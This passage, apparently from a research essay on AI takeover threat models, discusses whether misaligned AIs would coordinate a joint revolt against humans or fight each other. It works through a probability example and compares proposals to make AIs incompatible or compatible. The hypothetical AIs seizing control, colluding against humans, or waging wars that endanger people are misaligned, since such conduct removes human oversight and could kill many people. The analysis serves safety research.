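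Misaligned AIs would have less reason to be careful, since *w* measures only what the AIs care about. They could fight over chips and power stations while treating farmland and clean water as unimportant. Goldstein, writing about a war between AIs and humans, points out that biological and chemical weapons may not harm AIs, and that many data centers may be inside cities, where an attack would kill large numbers of people. Both points also apply to a war between AIs, which could therefore be fatal for humans even if it destroyed little that the AIs value.

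Dividing the AIs can help humans less than it seems to. Suppose disagreement lowers the chance of a joint revolt from 40% to 20%. If 60% of revolts succeed, the chance that humans lose control falls from 24% to 12%. But suppose that in the 80% of cases without a joint revolt, the AIs now have a 15% chance of fighting a war that humans wouldn't survive. That adds 12 percentage points, which brings the total risk back to 24%. If the war were less destructive, or humans could stop it early, they would be better off than if the AIs had agreed.

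This makes it hard to say how developers should design AIs to bargain. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different architectures so that they have trouble acting together. He cites Thomas Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. Torges wants developers to make their AIs compatible, for example by coordinating their training, or to build a single system together. Compatibility is clearly better if the AIs do what their developers want. If the AIs are misaligned, compatibility makes a war between them less likely, but it also gives each AI more reason to expect that a revolt would end in an agreed division.
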